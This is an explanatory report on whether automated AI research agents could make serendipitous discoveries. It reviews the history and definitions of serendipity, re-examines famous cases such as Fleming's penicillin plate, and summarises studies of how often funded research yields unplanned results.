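# Whether automated AI research could reproduce serendipitous scientific discovery

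## What serendipity in research is, and why it matters for forecasts about AI

Serendipity in research is the discovery of something valuable that the research was not looking for, by someone able to see its worth. Penicillin is the standard example. The opposite of serendipity is directed discovery, in which a finding answers the question the researchers set out to answer. Scholars have argued since the 1940s about how much of science depends on serendipity, largely because the answer bears on whether governments should direct research money toward particular goals. The question now also matters for forecasts about AI. The leading AI companies want to hand much of their own research over to AI systems, and some forecasters expect progress to speed up sharply once they do. Those forecasts rely on a large increase in research effort. But some breakthroughs did not come from effort directed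 at them, and it is not obvious that much more directed effort would produce more breakthroughs of that kind.

### The take-off argument

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems add to the workforce doing AI research, and the larger workforce then builds better and faster AI researchers. If each cycle is faster than the last, years of advances would fit into months, a period known as a take-off or, in the paper's term, an "intelligence explosion". Only thousands of people now do research at the frontier companies. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match experts at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. AI systems already do some of the research at Anthropic, which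 makes the Claude models. The company reports that the share of its research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Chan and colleagues also list what could slow the loop: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, processes that take time, such as long training runs, and tasks that resist automation. They concede that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be. Serendipitous discovery may be one of them. Others doubt that the loop would sustain itself. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to do so. His objection would hold even if AI systems were very good at exploiting accidents.

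### From Walpole to Merton

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a letter of 28 January 1754, which The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) reprints. Walpole had spotted a link between two Italian families in an old book of coats of arms. He compared this to the discoveries in a fairy tale, "The Three Princes of Serendip", whose heroes kept finding things "by accidents and sagacity" that they were not looking for. One prince worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had recently travelled the same road, because the grass had been eaten only on the left, where it was worse. Walpole specified that "no discovery of a thing you are looking for comes under this description".

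The definition combines luck and skill, but later users emphasised one or the other. According to a history of the word in American Scientist, some scientists used it to stress the accidents in a situation, while others treated serendipity as a personal capacity. Louis Pasteur's much-repeated remark that chance favours only prepared minds reflects the second view. A "prepared mind", in this sense, is whatever lets one observer see value in an accident that others overlook. Automated research should be able to supply more accidents by running more experiments, if accidents are what is scarce. But if preparation is scarce, success depends on whether an AI system that has absorbed much of the scientific literature is thereby prepared, which is much harder to judge.

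The American sociologist Robert K. Merton made the word "serendipity" into a concept. *Serendipity and its study* (Foster and Ellis, 2014) traces his use of it from a footnote of 1945 to a paper of 1948 on what he called the "serendipity pattern", the fairly common experience of observing "an unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" that gives rise to a new theory or extends an old one. The datum is unanticipated if a test of one hypothesis produces a by-product that bears on theories not in question when the work began. It is anomalous if it conflicts with prevailing theory or with other established facts. It is strategic if it has implications for general theory. A bizarre reading from a broken thermometer is unanticipated and anomalous but has no implications for theory, and a researcher has to judge this because it can't be determined from the reading alone.

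### Accidents that solve the problem in hand

Walpole's condition excludes one of the best-known stories in the literature. Charles Goodyear spent about ten years trying to make rubber that would keep its properties when the temperature changed. He found out how when a mixture of rubber and sulphur accidentally touched a hot stove. In 1989 Royston Roberts coined the term "pseudoserendipity" for cases like this, where an accident leads researchers to what they were already looking for. Merton had thought Walpole's condition too restrictive.

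The difference between finding what you sought by accident and finding something nobody was looking for has practical consequences for an automated system. A program that scored rubber samples for stability would have recorded Goodyear's accident as its best result so far and continued from there, without needing any curiosity. But it would have discarded a sample that was worthless as rubber and valuable as something else. From here on, "serendipity" alone means a finding that nobody was looking for.

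Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, keeps both kinds and adds two more in *Serendipity* (2017). He spent six months in Merton's archive, built a database of more than a hundred examples, and sorted them by whether the researchers had a defined problem in mind and what sort of problem the discovery solved. He named the four types after Walpole, Merton, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

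| Type | The search | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Aimed at a defined problem | A different problem | In 1897 Buchner, trying to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation, found that yeast extract with no whole cells in it still ferments sugar |
| Mertonian | Aimed at a defined problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Goodyear's rubber on the stove |
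| Bushian | No particular problem | A problem that already existed | In 1879 Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and traced it to saccharin |
| Stephanian | No particular problem | A problem that arose later | In 1903 Benedictus dropped a flask, saw that a dried film held the fragments together, and later thought of car windows |

Yaqub asked only that the examples be plausible and did not check each story, so the table shows the forms accidental discovery can take but not how often each occurs. Some examples are also hard to classify. A sugar import company set up the programme in which Fahlberg worked, which makes the search look less aimless. Goodyear's discovery would seem Bushian to someone who considered only the moment by the stove and ignored the ten years before it. Still, half of the types arise in research with a target, so giving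 an AI system a goal does not by itself rule out serendipity. That depends on how the system treats results unrelated to the goal.

Yaqub also describes four mechanisms, and thinks each is necessary to some degree but none is likely to be enough alone. In theory-led serendipity, a theory makes an odd event stand out. Judah Folkman believed that tumours need their own blood vessels to grow, so his team paid attention when a stray fungus stopped blood-vessel cells from growing in a dish. Observer-led serendipity depends on who is watching. About 500 people attended a 1912 demonstration of glowing gases, but only Georges Claude saw that neon could be used in a commercial lamp. Networks matter when a researcher needs someone else to explain a finding. Peter Agre kept finding an unwanted protein while trying to isolate a blood-group antigen, and a haematology professor suggested that the protein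 might be a channel through the cell membrane.

The remaining mechanism, error-borne serendipity, poses a particular problem for automation. Many scientists had measured how well bacteria and the viruses that infect them survive ultraviolet light, always under the same lighting. Kelner and Dulbecco were sloppier about where they put their plates, sometimes leaving them near the window and sometimes not, and so found that daylight changes the survival rate. A laboratory robot that repeated the procedure identically would have missed this effect, as the more careful scientists did. Yaqub warns that the pursuit of efficiency could suppress discoveries of this sort. AI systems also make plenty of mistakes, but a mistake helps only if someone can trace the strange result back to it.

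### A label that comes afterwards

In *On Serendipity in Science*, the philosopher Samantha Copeland (2017) argues that serendipity is a relation between a whole process and its result, rather than one person's flash of insight, as it is often described. The result is only indirectly related to the intentions behind the work. On this account Goodyear qualifies after all, because he was not using the stove to test any idea about heating rubber. It also follows that nobody can call a discovery serendipitous in advance, because it becomes so only once it has a valuable outcome and people look back and see which odd event mattered.

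Copeland gives the example of two scientists, Thomas and Kellner, who separately noticed that the ears of their experimental rabbits had gone floppy. Both found this strange and worth following up. Thomas eventually investigated it far enough to learn how the enzyme papain affects ear cartilage, while Kellner went on to different research. Only Thomas made a serendipitous discovery, even though their original observations did not differ in any way that mattered.

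Comparing famous human discoveries with the measured failures of AI systems is not a fair test of either, for two reasons. An odd result that an AI system logged in 2026 may not prove important until 2036, so recent systems will appear to have made few serendipitous discoveries. People also remember the accidents that human scientists noticed, while the ones they missed left almost no record. Anyone who tests an AI system on a planted anomaly, by contrast, sees every miss.

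### Encounter, notice, pursue

This report divides an accidental discovery into three steps. In the *encounter*, an odd event occurs and something records it. To *notice* is to recognize the event as an anomaly, a result that contradicts what the researcher expected or the accepted theory predicted. To *pursue* is to spend effort on the anomaly. This working division is the report's own, and it is coarser than the models that Copeland reviews, which add stages of reflection and end with the valuable outcome.

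The 2026 essay *What would it take for AI to discover penicillin* uses a thought experiment to show how an automated laboratory could produce an important result without detecting it. The laboratory inserts engineered DNA into bacteria and adjusts the DNA to maximize their production of a chemical. One failed design codes for a powerful new antibiotic, which kills the bacteria. The yield is therefore 0%, and the algorithm learns to avoid similar designs. Measuring the mass of living bacteria as well would have provided a clue, but the laboratory scored designs only on yield.

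The essay also considers a variant in which the by-product is a superb optical marker but the laboratory has no camera that can detect it. Then even the encounter fails, and a better algorithm would not help, because there is no record to examine. Pursuit is difficult too, because a dish of dead bacteria usually means that equipment has broken. Telling an antibiotic from a malfunction requires further experiments, which take time that the laboratory could have spent on yield. These cases are not evidence about real laboratories, but they distinguish three problems that need different solutions: better instruments, a wider view of the data, and a budget for following leads that will mostly come to nothing.

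### What an AI research agent is

Most of the systems at issue combine a *base model*, the trained language model that produces text, with a *scaffold*, the software that lets the model act. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop in which the scaffold formats a prompt, passes the model's requests to tools such as a program interpreter or a laboratory instrument, adds the results to the conversation, and repeats until a stopping rule applies. The model and scaffold together are an AI research agent if they plan, run experiments or analyses, and report. *Kosmos* (2025) describes one such agent. A user supplies a dataset and an open-ended objective, and the system spends up to 12 hours on cycles of data analysis, literature search and hypothesis generation before it writes up its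 findings.

The base model may fail to flag a strange number, and the scaffold may never show it the number or may stop the run as soon as the task is complete. Whether an agent pursues an anomaly also depends on its goal. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on agents for cosmology, treats autonomous discovery as a search for the course of action with the highest expected value under some measure of worth. Somebody still has to define that measure, which the paper says might include spotting unexpected patterns when the work is open-ended.

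*Automated AI R&D* means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes its full form as covering the entire cycle, from formulating research questions and designing experiments to building, testing and refining the new system. The take-off argument therefore depends on AI systems that can choose research questions, not just program quickly.

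### Three questions that are easy to run together

Debate about AI and serendipity tends to slide between claims that need different evidence.

One question is whether AI agents can make accidental discoveries at all. A single well-documented case would settle that. The physicist Mario Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion treat the general version of the question as open. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), they ask whether curiosity, surprise and interest can take a form that a machine could compute and pursue, and whether existing mathematical proxies for surprise capture what motivates human scientists. A machine might not need these feelings if it had some other reason to follow up odd results.

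Opinions differ on whether agents will make serendipitous discoveries as often as people do. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that such discoveries might become more common as AI spreads through the sciences, perhaps even the norm. *Operationalizing Serendipity* (2025) warns that automated experiments tuned for efficiency can easily miss important ones. Both could be right, because "as often" may mean per experiment or per year. Suppose, for illustration, that agents run a hundred times as many experiments as people but are one-twentieth as likely to make a serendipitous discovery in each. They would still make five times as many serendipitous discoveries per year. If directed discoveries kept pace with the number of experiments, they would grow a hundredfold, so serendipitous ones would make up a smaller share of all discoveries.

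That scarcity matters only to the extent that AI progress relies on unplanned findings, and it may not rely on them much. *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can reach new scientific insights, notes that agents search and optimise especially well when objectives are explicit and outcomes verifiable, and Chan and colleagues observe that AI research has many clear measures of success. An agent could be very bad at noticing a new antibiotic and still train a better language model. But if no current measure would reward the next large advance in AI, millions of agents could spend a long time improving results on measures that don't lead to it.

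## Famous accidental discoveries, and how far the stories hold up

Arguments about serendipity usually start from a few famous cases, and penicillin tends to come first. In the popular version, the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming went on holiday in the summer of 1928 and left plates of staphylococci, a common disease-causing bacterium, on his bench at St Mary's Hospital in London. A mould spore drifted in through an open window and landed on one plate. Fleming came back on 3 September, saw that the bacteria around the mould had dissolved, and had discovered a life-saving drug. Parts of this story are true, but bacteriologists and historians have disagreed for decades about which parts, and the answer affects what we can learn from the case about automated research.

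### The penicillin plate

Fleming (1929), in *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium*, wrote that he had set some plates aside, that opening them for inspection let in various micro-organisms, and that the staphylococcus colonies around one large colony of mould turned transparent. He did not say where the spores came from, and noted only that the mould was "not uncommon in the air of the laboratory". *The Penicillin Myth* (Blake, 2025) traces the story of the open window to 1945, when Fleming told a writer that the spore had blown in from the street. The next year, he repeated this in one speech and said in another that he had no idea where the spore came from. Colleagues remembered that he hardly ever opened the window.

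The biology is a bigger problem for Fleming's story. Penicillin stops bacteria from building cell walls, so it kills growing cells but leaves a mature colony looking much the same. In 1944 Margaret Jennings spread purified penicillin over fully grown staphylococci and saw no change. In 1965 W. D. Foster dropped penicillin crystals directly onto the colonies, with the same result. Another researcher found that the mould would not grow on a plate already full of staphylococci. Growing the mould first and adding the bacteria days later easily produces a plate like Fleming's, but no bacteriologist would knowingly start an experiment on a mouldy plate.

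Ronald Hare, who had worked in Fleming's department in 1928, published a solution in 1970. He proposed that the spore landed at about the time Fleming added the bacteria, and that Fleming did not incubate the plate. Staphylococci grow best at body temperature, while Fleming's mould grew fastest at about 20 °C, so in a cool room the mould would get several days' start. Hare tried this on his own bench in cold weather, and by the fifth day he had a plate almost identical to the one in Fleming's photograph. The method worked reliably if the temperature stayed below 20 °C for four or five days. Hare found a suitable period in the weather records, which showed that a heatwave ended on 28 July 1928 and that the temperature rose above 20 °C on only two of the next nine days. He thought the spore came from the floor below, where C. J. La Touche grew moulds from asthma patients' homes without using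 the hoods that normally contain spores.

*Preparation of culture plates demonstrating anti-Staphylococcus aureus activity of Penicillium sp* (Ichikawa and Ishibashi, 2026) supports the temperature part of this account. Ichikawa and Ishibashi wanted a plate like Fleming's for teaching, so they put mould and staphylococci on the same plate. They got a clear zone after five days at 20 °C, whereas at 35 °C the mould did not grow within a day. But they transplanted a piece of grown mould, which had an advantage over a stray spore, and no experiment can show that Fleming left his plate out of the incubator.

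The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein proposed a rival account in 1989. Fleming's first notebook entry about the mould is dated 30 October, eight weeks after his return, and describes a planned experiment in which he grew the mould first. He had spent years testing tears, eggs, slime and flowers for lysozyme, an enzyme he had discovered that dissolves some bacteria. Root-Bernstein suggests that Fleming gave a stray mould a routine test for lysozyme and was surprised when it affected bacteria that lysozyme does not. On this account, the famous photograph shows a plate he prepared later as an illustration.

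Blake prefers this account because Hare's needs so many coincidences. The science writer Saloni Dattani read Hare's notes and letters and sides with Hare (Dattani (2026), in *Science isn't a series of lucky accidents*). The coincidences are a weaker objection than they seem, because bacteriologists had been contaminating plates for decades and people ask about this plate only because it led to penicillin. Hare remarked that if ordinary contamination were enough, someone would probably have discovered penicillin while Fleming was still a child. But Hare did not explain the eight-week gap. If Root-Bernstein is right, Fleming was looking for one substance that dissolves bacteria and found another, which is much closer to directed discovery than the popular story suggests.

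### Seventeen years of pursuit

The encounter was mostly luck, at least on Hare's account, but Fleming had a habit that helped. A colleague quoted in a 1986 review in The New York Review of Books recalled that Fleming kept his cultures for two or three weeks and looked at each one before throwing it away. An automated laboratory could copy that habit cheaply by photographing every plate before disposal.

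Fleming almost failed to notice the effect. By the usual account, he had already inspected the plate and discarded it onto a tray of antiseptic, where it happened to stay dry. When a former assistant, D. M. Pryce, dropped in, Fleming picked up a few plates to show him, looked at this one again and said "That's funny". *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?* (Sand, 2019) quotes Fleming's biographer Gwyn Macfarlane, who credits him with a flair for telling the important from the trivial, although Fleming had passed over the plate the first time. Hare and other colleagues also saw it and went back to work they thought more important.

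Fleming followed up his discovery well at first. He tested the mould broth on many kinds of bacteria. He tried eight other strains of *Penicillium* and found only one that produced the substance, apparently the same strain as the original. He injected the broth into a rabbit and a mouse and found it harmless. But he never infected a mouse and then treated it, although Macfarlane calculates that the broth was strong enough for the test to have worked. He suggested penicillin as an antiseptic, but the title of his paper mentioned a more modest use, clearing unwanted bacteria from cultures so that a bacillus then thought to cause influenza could grow alone. Two young doctors tried to purify penicillin and found that it soon lost its activity. Between 1930 and 1940 Fleming published or delivered 27 papers and lectures without mentioning penicillin.

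Fleming's department kept the mould alive because it made the broth every week for its vaccine work. Fleming also gave samples of the mould to other laboratories, including one at Oxford. The biochemist Ernst Chain later collected references there to about 200 papers on how microbes suppress one another. Fleming's paper interested him partly because he mistook penicillin for a kind of lysozyme. In May 1940 Chain's professor, Howard Florey, injected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci and gave four of them mould extract. The untreated mice were dead the next day, and the treated ones stayed healthy.

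That test came almost twelve years after the plate, and American factories did not make enough penicillin for all the Allied war casualties until 1945. The Conversation's *Myth about how science progresses is built on a misreading* attributes the delay to the difficulty of the work and to the fact that penicillin's potential was not obvious at the time. An AI research agent might have repeated Chain's literature search in an afternoon, but it would still have needed the mice and enough containers to grow the mould. Florey's team used hundreds of bedpans because wartime shortages left them without proper dishes.

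### Chicken cholera and X-rays

Another famous story concerns Louis Pasteur's vaccine against chicken cholera. Pasteur supposedly went on holiday in the summer of 1879 and left cultures of the bacterium standing in his laboratory. In the autumn, the stale cultures made hens ill without killing them, and the same hens then survived a deadly dose of fresh culture. Pasteur immediately realized that he had vaccinated them.

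Pasteur's family kept his notebooks private for decades. After studying them, Cadeddu (1985), in *Pasteur et le choléra des poules*, concluded that chance had no importance in the discovery and that Pasteur's assistant Émile Roux played a major part. The historical review *Louis Pasteur* reports that the relevant notebook has no entries between July and November 1879, when Pasteur was away, and that the entries from mid-November deal with other diseases. On 14 January 1880, months after his supposed insight, Pasteur was still asking in the notebook when to take the microbe so that it would vaccinate.

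Cadeddu also traced how the story grew. Charles Chamberland, who worked with Pasteur, published an account in 1883 that contained no accident. The holiday and the astonished onlookers first appeared in an 1896 tribute by Pasteur's successor, Émile Duclaux. Pasteur's son-in-law openly attributed the discovery to chance in 1900, and later writers repeated the story.

Still, Pasteur's notebooks cannot establish what his assistant, Roux, did in the lab while Pasteur was on holiday. Dattani writes that Roux did the key experiments deliberately during that time. Trehiou (2016), drawing on transcriptions of the notebooks, says that nobody knows what Roux did that summer. Some culture may well have aged by accident, but the notebooks do rule out the story that Pasteur understood everything in a single moment that autumn.

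Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while working in a dark room with a cathode-ray tube, a glass tube that carries an electric discharge. He noticed a nearby screen glowing even though he had wrapped the tube in cardboard. Röntgen arranged for his notes to be burned after his death, so Dattani regards the story of an accidental discovery as only a hypothesis. No document contradicts it, but without the notes nobody can tell whether the glow surprised him or he had put the screen there to look for it.

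### Sildenafil and the microwave background

Dattani expects that some discoveries described as accidental really were, especially in medicine, where researchers fairly often test a drug for one disease and find that it works for another. Researchers were testing sildenafil, later sold as Viagra, for angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, when they discovered its effect on erections. Side effects are hard to predict, but investigators in clinical trials must record them whether or not they relate to the disease. The trial procedures therefore exposed researchers to the effect and did much to ensure that they noticed it, and its commercial value made it easy to decide to pursue.

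The discovery of the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, really was an accident too. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories in New Jersey were preparing a large horn-shaped antenna for radio astronomy. Wherever they pointed it, they picked up unexplained noise equivalent to a temperature of about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. The noise remained after they checked the equipment and removed a pair of pigeons. They learned of a possible explanation only when they heard about theoretical work at Princeton University. Their 1965 paper reported the excess noise and left its cosmic explanation to a companion paper from Princeton, so the story doesn't depend on later memories. They could recognise the anomaly because they had measured the antenna's other sources of noise carefully enough to know what the total should be.

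### Accident or systematic work

Dattani's larger complaint is that discoveries called accidents sometimes came from deliberate searching. Pasteur and Roux did hundreds of experiments in search of reliable ways to make vaccines. She also cites the writer Niko McCarty, who traced two supposedly serendipitous advances in biology, green fluorescent protein and nanopore sequencing (a way of reading DNA), to systematic trial and error. McCarty's main example is optogenetics, a technique for controlling nerve cells with light. Its inventors wrote down exactly what they needed and listed every way they could imagine to get it. McCarty calls this "engineered serendipity", but the inventors found what they were looking for, so by the definition used here it is directed discovery.

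If many famous accidents were really like this, automating research would lose less, because an AI agent can draw up requirements and work through a long list of options. But for penicillin, the case Dattani researched most closely, she accepts Hare's account, which involves more luck than the popular story. Systematic work can also produce accidents, since someone who does hundreds of experiments has hundreds of chances to see something odd. Dattani's examples show that the popular versions are unreliable, but are too few and too famous to show what share of discoveries were accidental.

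### Kuhn on anomalies

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn argued that most research fills in details within an accepted framework, or "paradigm", which gives researchers their expectations. In his account, discovery begins when someone notices that nature has violated those expectations (de Rond and Thietart, *The Structure of Serendipity*, 2005).

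Scientists can take a long time to recognise an anomaly. Kuhn illustrated this with a psychology experiment in which people saw playing cards for a fraction of a second. A few cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades, and most people confidently named them as normal cards. With longer looks, they grew uneasy, and most eventually saw what was wrong, though a few never did. Scientists may likewise overlook an anomaly at first or blame the equipment. If it persists, they usually adjust the theory until they would expect the odd result. Occasionally no adjustment can account for an important anomaly and the field loses confidence in its theory, but scientists abandon the theory only when they have a replacement.

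X-rays were at first overlooked and then doubted. Kuhn pointed out that many laboratories had cathode-ray tubes and must have been producing the rays without knowing it, and the physicist Lord Kelvin at first thought the announcement was a hoax. Penicillin may have been a milder case, in which a new finding was absorbed into existing ideas. Fleming assumed that it dissolved mature colonies, which lysozyme can do and penicillin cannot, so he seems to have fitted the new substance into a category he already had.

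A language model trained on the scientific literature absorbs the expectations of current theory, and Kuhn's account suggests that this both helps and hinders discovery. An anomaly stands out only to someone who knows precisely what should have happened, and a model trained on many fields may be able to predict the expected result more often than a specialist can. But scientists usually decide which strange readings are errors before they publish, and leave them out. The model's training data therefore contains many results that fit the theory and few that were wrongly discarded, so the model may be too quick to explain a real anomaly as a fault. Kuhn's theory cannot settle which effect is stronger, so this would have to be tested by experiments on the models themselves.

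### Would someone else have found it?

Even a genuine accident may affect only when a discovery is made and who gets the credit, if others would soon have made it anyway. *Alexander Fleming*, in the London Review of Books, argues that if the discoverers of insulin had failed, others would probably have succeeded within a few years, because physiology and biochemistry had reached the right stage.

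The argument works well for the microwave background. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton had concluded that such radiation might exist and was already building a receiver to look for it when Penzias telephoned. The group also detected the radiation soon afterwards. Penzias and Wilson's accident brought the discovery forward by perhaps a year.

Penicillin is harder to judge. De Rond and Thietart report that at least seven scientists had confirmed the effect of moulds on bacteria decades before Fleming. Joseph Lister saw it in 1871 and John Tyndall in 1875. In 1897 a French medical student, Ernest Duchesne, successfully tested a mould-based treatment on animals, but he died before he could take it further. The observation was therefore a multiple discovery, but half a century of such observations had not produced a usable antibiotic. Wainwright and Swan (1986) report in *C.G. Paine and the Earliest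 Surviving Clinical Records of Penicillin Therapy* that for eleven years after Fleming's paper, neither he nor anyone else did much to develop penicillin as a treatment.

Without Fleming's plate, Chain would still have had his other references and might have started with another substance. Some antibiotic would probably have followed, but we have no strong reason to think it would have been ready by 1945. Many more people would have died if it had been delayed by even a few years.

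The harm from missing an accidental discovery depends on how soon someone else would make it, which depends on having researchers who look at different things for different reasons. Dicke came to the microwave background from cosmology, and Penzias and Wilson came to it from a noisy antenna. If a million copies of one AI model all tended to dismiss the same results, they might be much less likely than a million people to catch a discovery that one of them had missed.

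### What case histories leave out

People collect stories of accidental discoveries because the discoveries mattered, so the stories cannot show how often following up an odd result leads to something important. Fleming warned that an extraordinary appearance is usually a false alarm.

The people who tell the stories often have a stake in them, too. Duclaux was honouring his predecessor. Hare had once been a candidate to write Fleming's authorised biography, according to Wellcome Collection's *The discovery of penicillin*, and the biographer who got the job popularised the window story. Goldsworthy and McFarlane's *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin* (2002) says the version taught to children follows a traditional quest story, in which Fleming searches in vain, recognises his prize at once and then battles the medical establishment. Scientists may also have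 had practical reasons to hide what happened. Dattani's *The trouble with serendipity* (2026), the newsletter version of her column, cites the historian Gerald Geison's suggestion that Pasteur kept his method secret because it was simple enough for competitors to apply to other vaccines.

The largest gap in the evidence is the accidents that nobody followed up, since they leave almost no record. Hare admitted that he and his colleagues glanced at Fleming's plate and promptly forgot it, but he had reason to mention this only because the plate later became famous.

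## How often research yields something other than what was planned

Counting how often research turns up something unplanned requires a large set of projects and a record of what each set out to do and what it found. American medical research comes closest to providing these, and its funders have argued for eighty years about how often this happens. In 1946 Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the new grants programme of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote that in normal research "the bypaths quite often lead to more important findings" than the original line of work. Sampat, in *Taking Stock*, contrasts this with the wartime programme that had just ended, in which officials picked urgent problems and paid for quick solutions, including the mass production of penicillin. Campaigners for research on particular diseases have wanted something closer to the wartime model ever since. The NIH's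 choice of targets matters less if most useful results come from research aimed at something else.

### Grants and the papers they produced

Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) made the largest count in *Unexpectedness in medical research*. Since 2008 the NIH has labelled its grants with categories such as "breast cancer", "tobacco" and "biotechnology", with an average of about six per grant. It does not label the resulting papers, so Aslan and colleagues trained a text classifier on grant abstracts and their NIH labels, then used it to label the abstracts of papers. They tested 11 algorithms on grants kept out of the training and chose the one that agreed best with the NIH. For the median grant, the NIH and the classifier agreed on 80% of the labels that either had assigned.

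Aslan and colleagues then matched 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016 with the resulting papers, which gave 1,251,826 grant-paper pairs. They called a category "unexpected" if the paper had it and the grant did not. In 70% of pairs the paper had at least one unexpected category, and on average 40% of a paper's categories were unexpected. But some NIH categories are nearly the same ("tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health"), so a paper could have an unexpected category without changing subject. After they merged similar categories into 32 groups, 58% of papers still had an unexpected category, and the average share fell to 33%.

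Some of the unexpected categories could be the classifier's mistakes. To estimate how many, the researchers randomly deleted unexpected categories, each at the rate at which the classifier wrongly assigned it. The merged figures fell only slightly, to 55% and 30%. They also had two expert reviewers classify 40 disease-focused grants and one paper from each by hand, using a different list of diseases. The abstracts were in scrambled order, so the reviewers couldn't tell which paper belonged to which grant. Of the 38 usable pairs, the classifier had flagged 19 as containing an unexpected disease, and the reviewers agreed about 18 of them. The reviewers also found a mismatch in 4 of the 19 pairs it had not flagged. The sample is small and covers only diseases, but it suggests that the classifier seldom reports a change of subject where there is none.

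Far fewer papers left their target altogether. Only 13% shared no category with their grant, or 11% after merging. Most of the rest kept at least part of the original subject and added something. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers give both sides of the old argument some support. There is less support for Van Slyke's stronger claim that the bypaths lead to *more important* findings. When Aslan and colleagues looked only at the most cited 10%, 5% or 1% of papers, the results changed by at most 1.4%, so if citations are any guide to importance, papers that strayed were no more important than the others.

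### Targeted calls

Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a narrowly defined area. Papers from these targeted calls were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category, even though one would expect a narrow call to produce fewer surprises. That estimate adjusts for factors such as the size of the grant and the institute that paid for it. The gap shrank to just under 3 points when Aslan and colleagues adjusted for the type of grant in more detail. For disease-focused grants, the share of unexpected categories was 3 to 4 points lower than for other grants, which is the expected direction but also a small effect.

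The way scientists apply for money may explain the odd result. An earlier study by Sampat found that 50–60% of papers fell outside the main disease area of the grant that funded them. Reviewing that study in 2015 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Mark McKenna pointed out that some applicants might have aimed at a particular institute simply because it had the money. A scientist might tailor a proposal to a narrow call and then publish on the subject she had meant to study all along. Her papers would then contain categories classed as unexpected, even though she had planned the work. Aslan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they warn that the investigators may have expected some of the results classed as unexpected.

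Whatever the cause, these scientists produced results outside their narrow targets. But a grant holder can depart from the plan and still have a successful career, while an AI agent scored only on its target may not have that freedom.

### Why 58% is not a rate of accidents

A paper often has a new category only because the grant abstract was incomplete. Weak evidence for this is that each extra category on a grant lowered the chance of an unexpected one in its papers by about 2 to 3 percentage points, as one would expect if sparse labelling created some of the apparent surprises. A change of category also does not measure a finding's value, so a dull paper on a neighbouring disease counts as much as a new antibiotic.

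The method also misses real accidents. If the NIH had paid Fleming to study staphylococci, his penicillin paper would probably have counted as expected, because both the paper and the grant would have fallen under infectious diseases. The 58% could therefore be higher or lower than the true rate of serendipity. It measures how often research extends beyond the category it was funded under, which is useful for deciding how to divide a budget among diseases.

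Patents are a better indication of value, since someone has to think a finding worth protecting. Sampat describes a study by Azoulay and colleagues that estimated the effect of extra NIH funding, using windfalls created by quirks of the review process. An additional $10 million led to about 2.3 more private-sector patents. By a rough calculation, half of these additional patents were for diseases outside the funding institute's main concern. The institute hadn't planned for them, though the scientists may have.

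*How unpredictable is research impact?* (Yaqub, Malkov and Siepel, 2023) compares the benefits to society that British researchers predicted when they applied for funding with those their universities later claimed in case studies for a national assessment. The two agreed in 76% of the 209 pairs of grant and case study. In the rest, about a quarter, the research brought a different benefit from the one predicted. But universities choose which cases to submit, and researchers who have promised a benefit have a reason to pursue it. In just over half of the cases, the researchers had also worked with outside partners, who presumably knew what they wanted from the research.

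### Journals that moved on the shelf

Counts like these cannot show how chance encounters affect a scientist's work, because scientists who have many may differ from those who have few. An experiment would assign encounters regardless of who wanted them. In *Serendipity in Science*, Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (2023) found a library cataloguing rule that had assigned them in nearly this way.

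In the 1980s scientists still searched the literature by walking along shelves. North American research libraries filed most journals alphabetically by title, but filed a journal under an organisation's name if the title included one. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* stood among the As, near the *American Midland Naturalist*. A new edition of the filing rules, officially adopted in 1981, ended this exception, and the medical journal moved to J, near the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society*. Doctors who went to fetch it now passed different journals, for reasons unrelated to medicine or their own interests.

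Nahm and colleagues identified 601 journals that the rule affected. They followed about 2.4 million papers by 523,511 scholars at 115 universities, whose libraries made the change at different times between 1979 and 1989. After a journal moved shelves, its readers cited its old neighbours less and its new neighbours more, and the effect was strongest for the journals closest to it. Scientists also became 1 to 5 percentage points more likely to cite a journal they had never cited before, from a baseline of about 69%.

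Nahm and colleagues mainly wanted to learn what makes a mind "prepared". Some scholars say it is openness to ideas that don't fit, and others say it is deep experience of a field. The study measured openness as the share of a scientist's past citations that went outside their main field, and depth of experience as the share of their past papers within it. It used later citations to judge how innovative a paper was, classing it as disruptive if it drew attention away from the work that came before it and consolidating if it drew attention towards that work.

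On average, the reshelving had no detectable effect on how innovative papers were. But open scientists benefited. After the change, the most open were 8% more likely than the least open to publish a disruptive paper, a difference of about 3 percentage points. Depth of experience made no significant difference to the likelihood of publishing a disruptive paper. The most specialised scientists became slightly less likely to cite unfamiliar journals and slightly more likely to publish consolidating papers. Nahm and colleagues suspect that the move made journals harder to find, so these scientists fell back on articles they already had.

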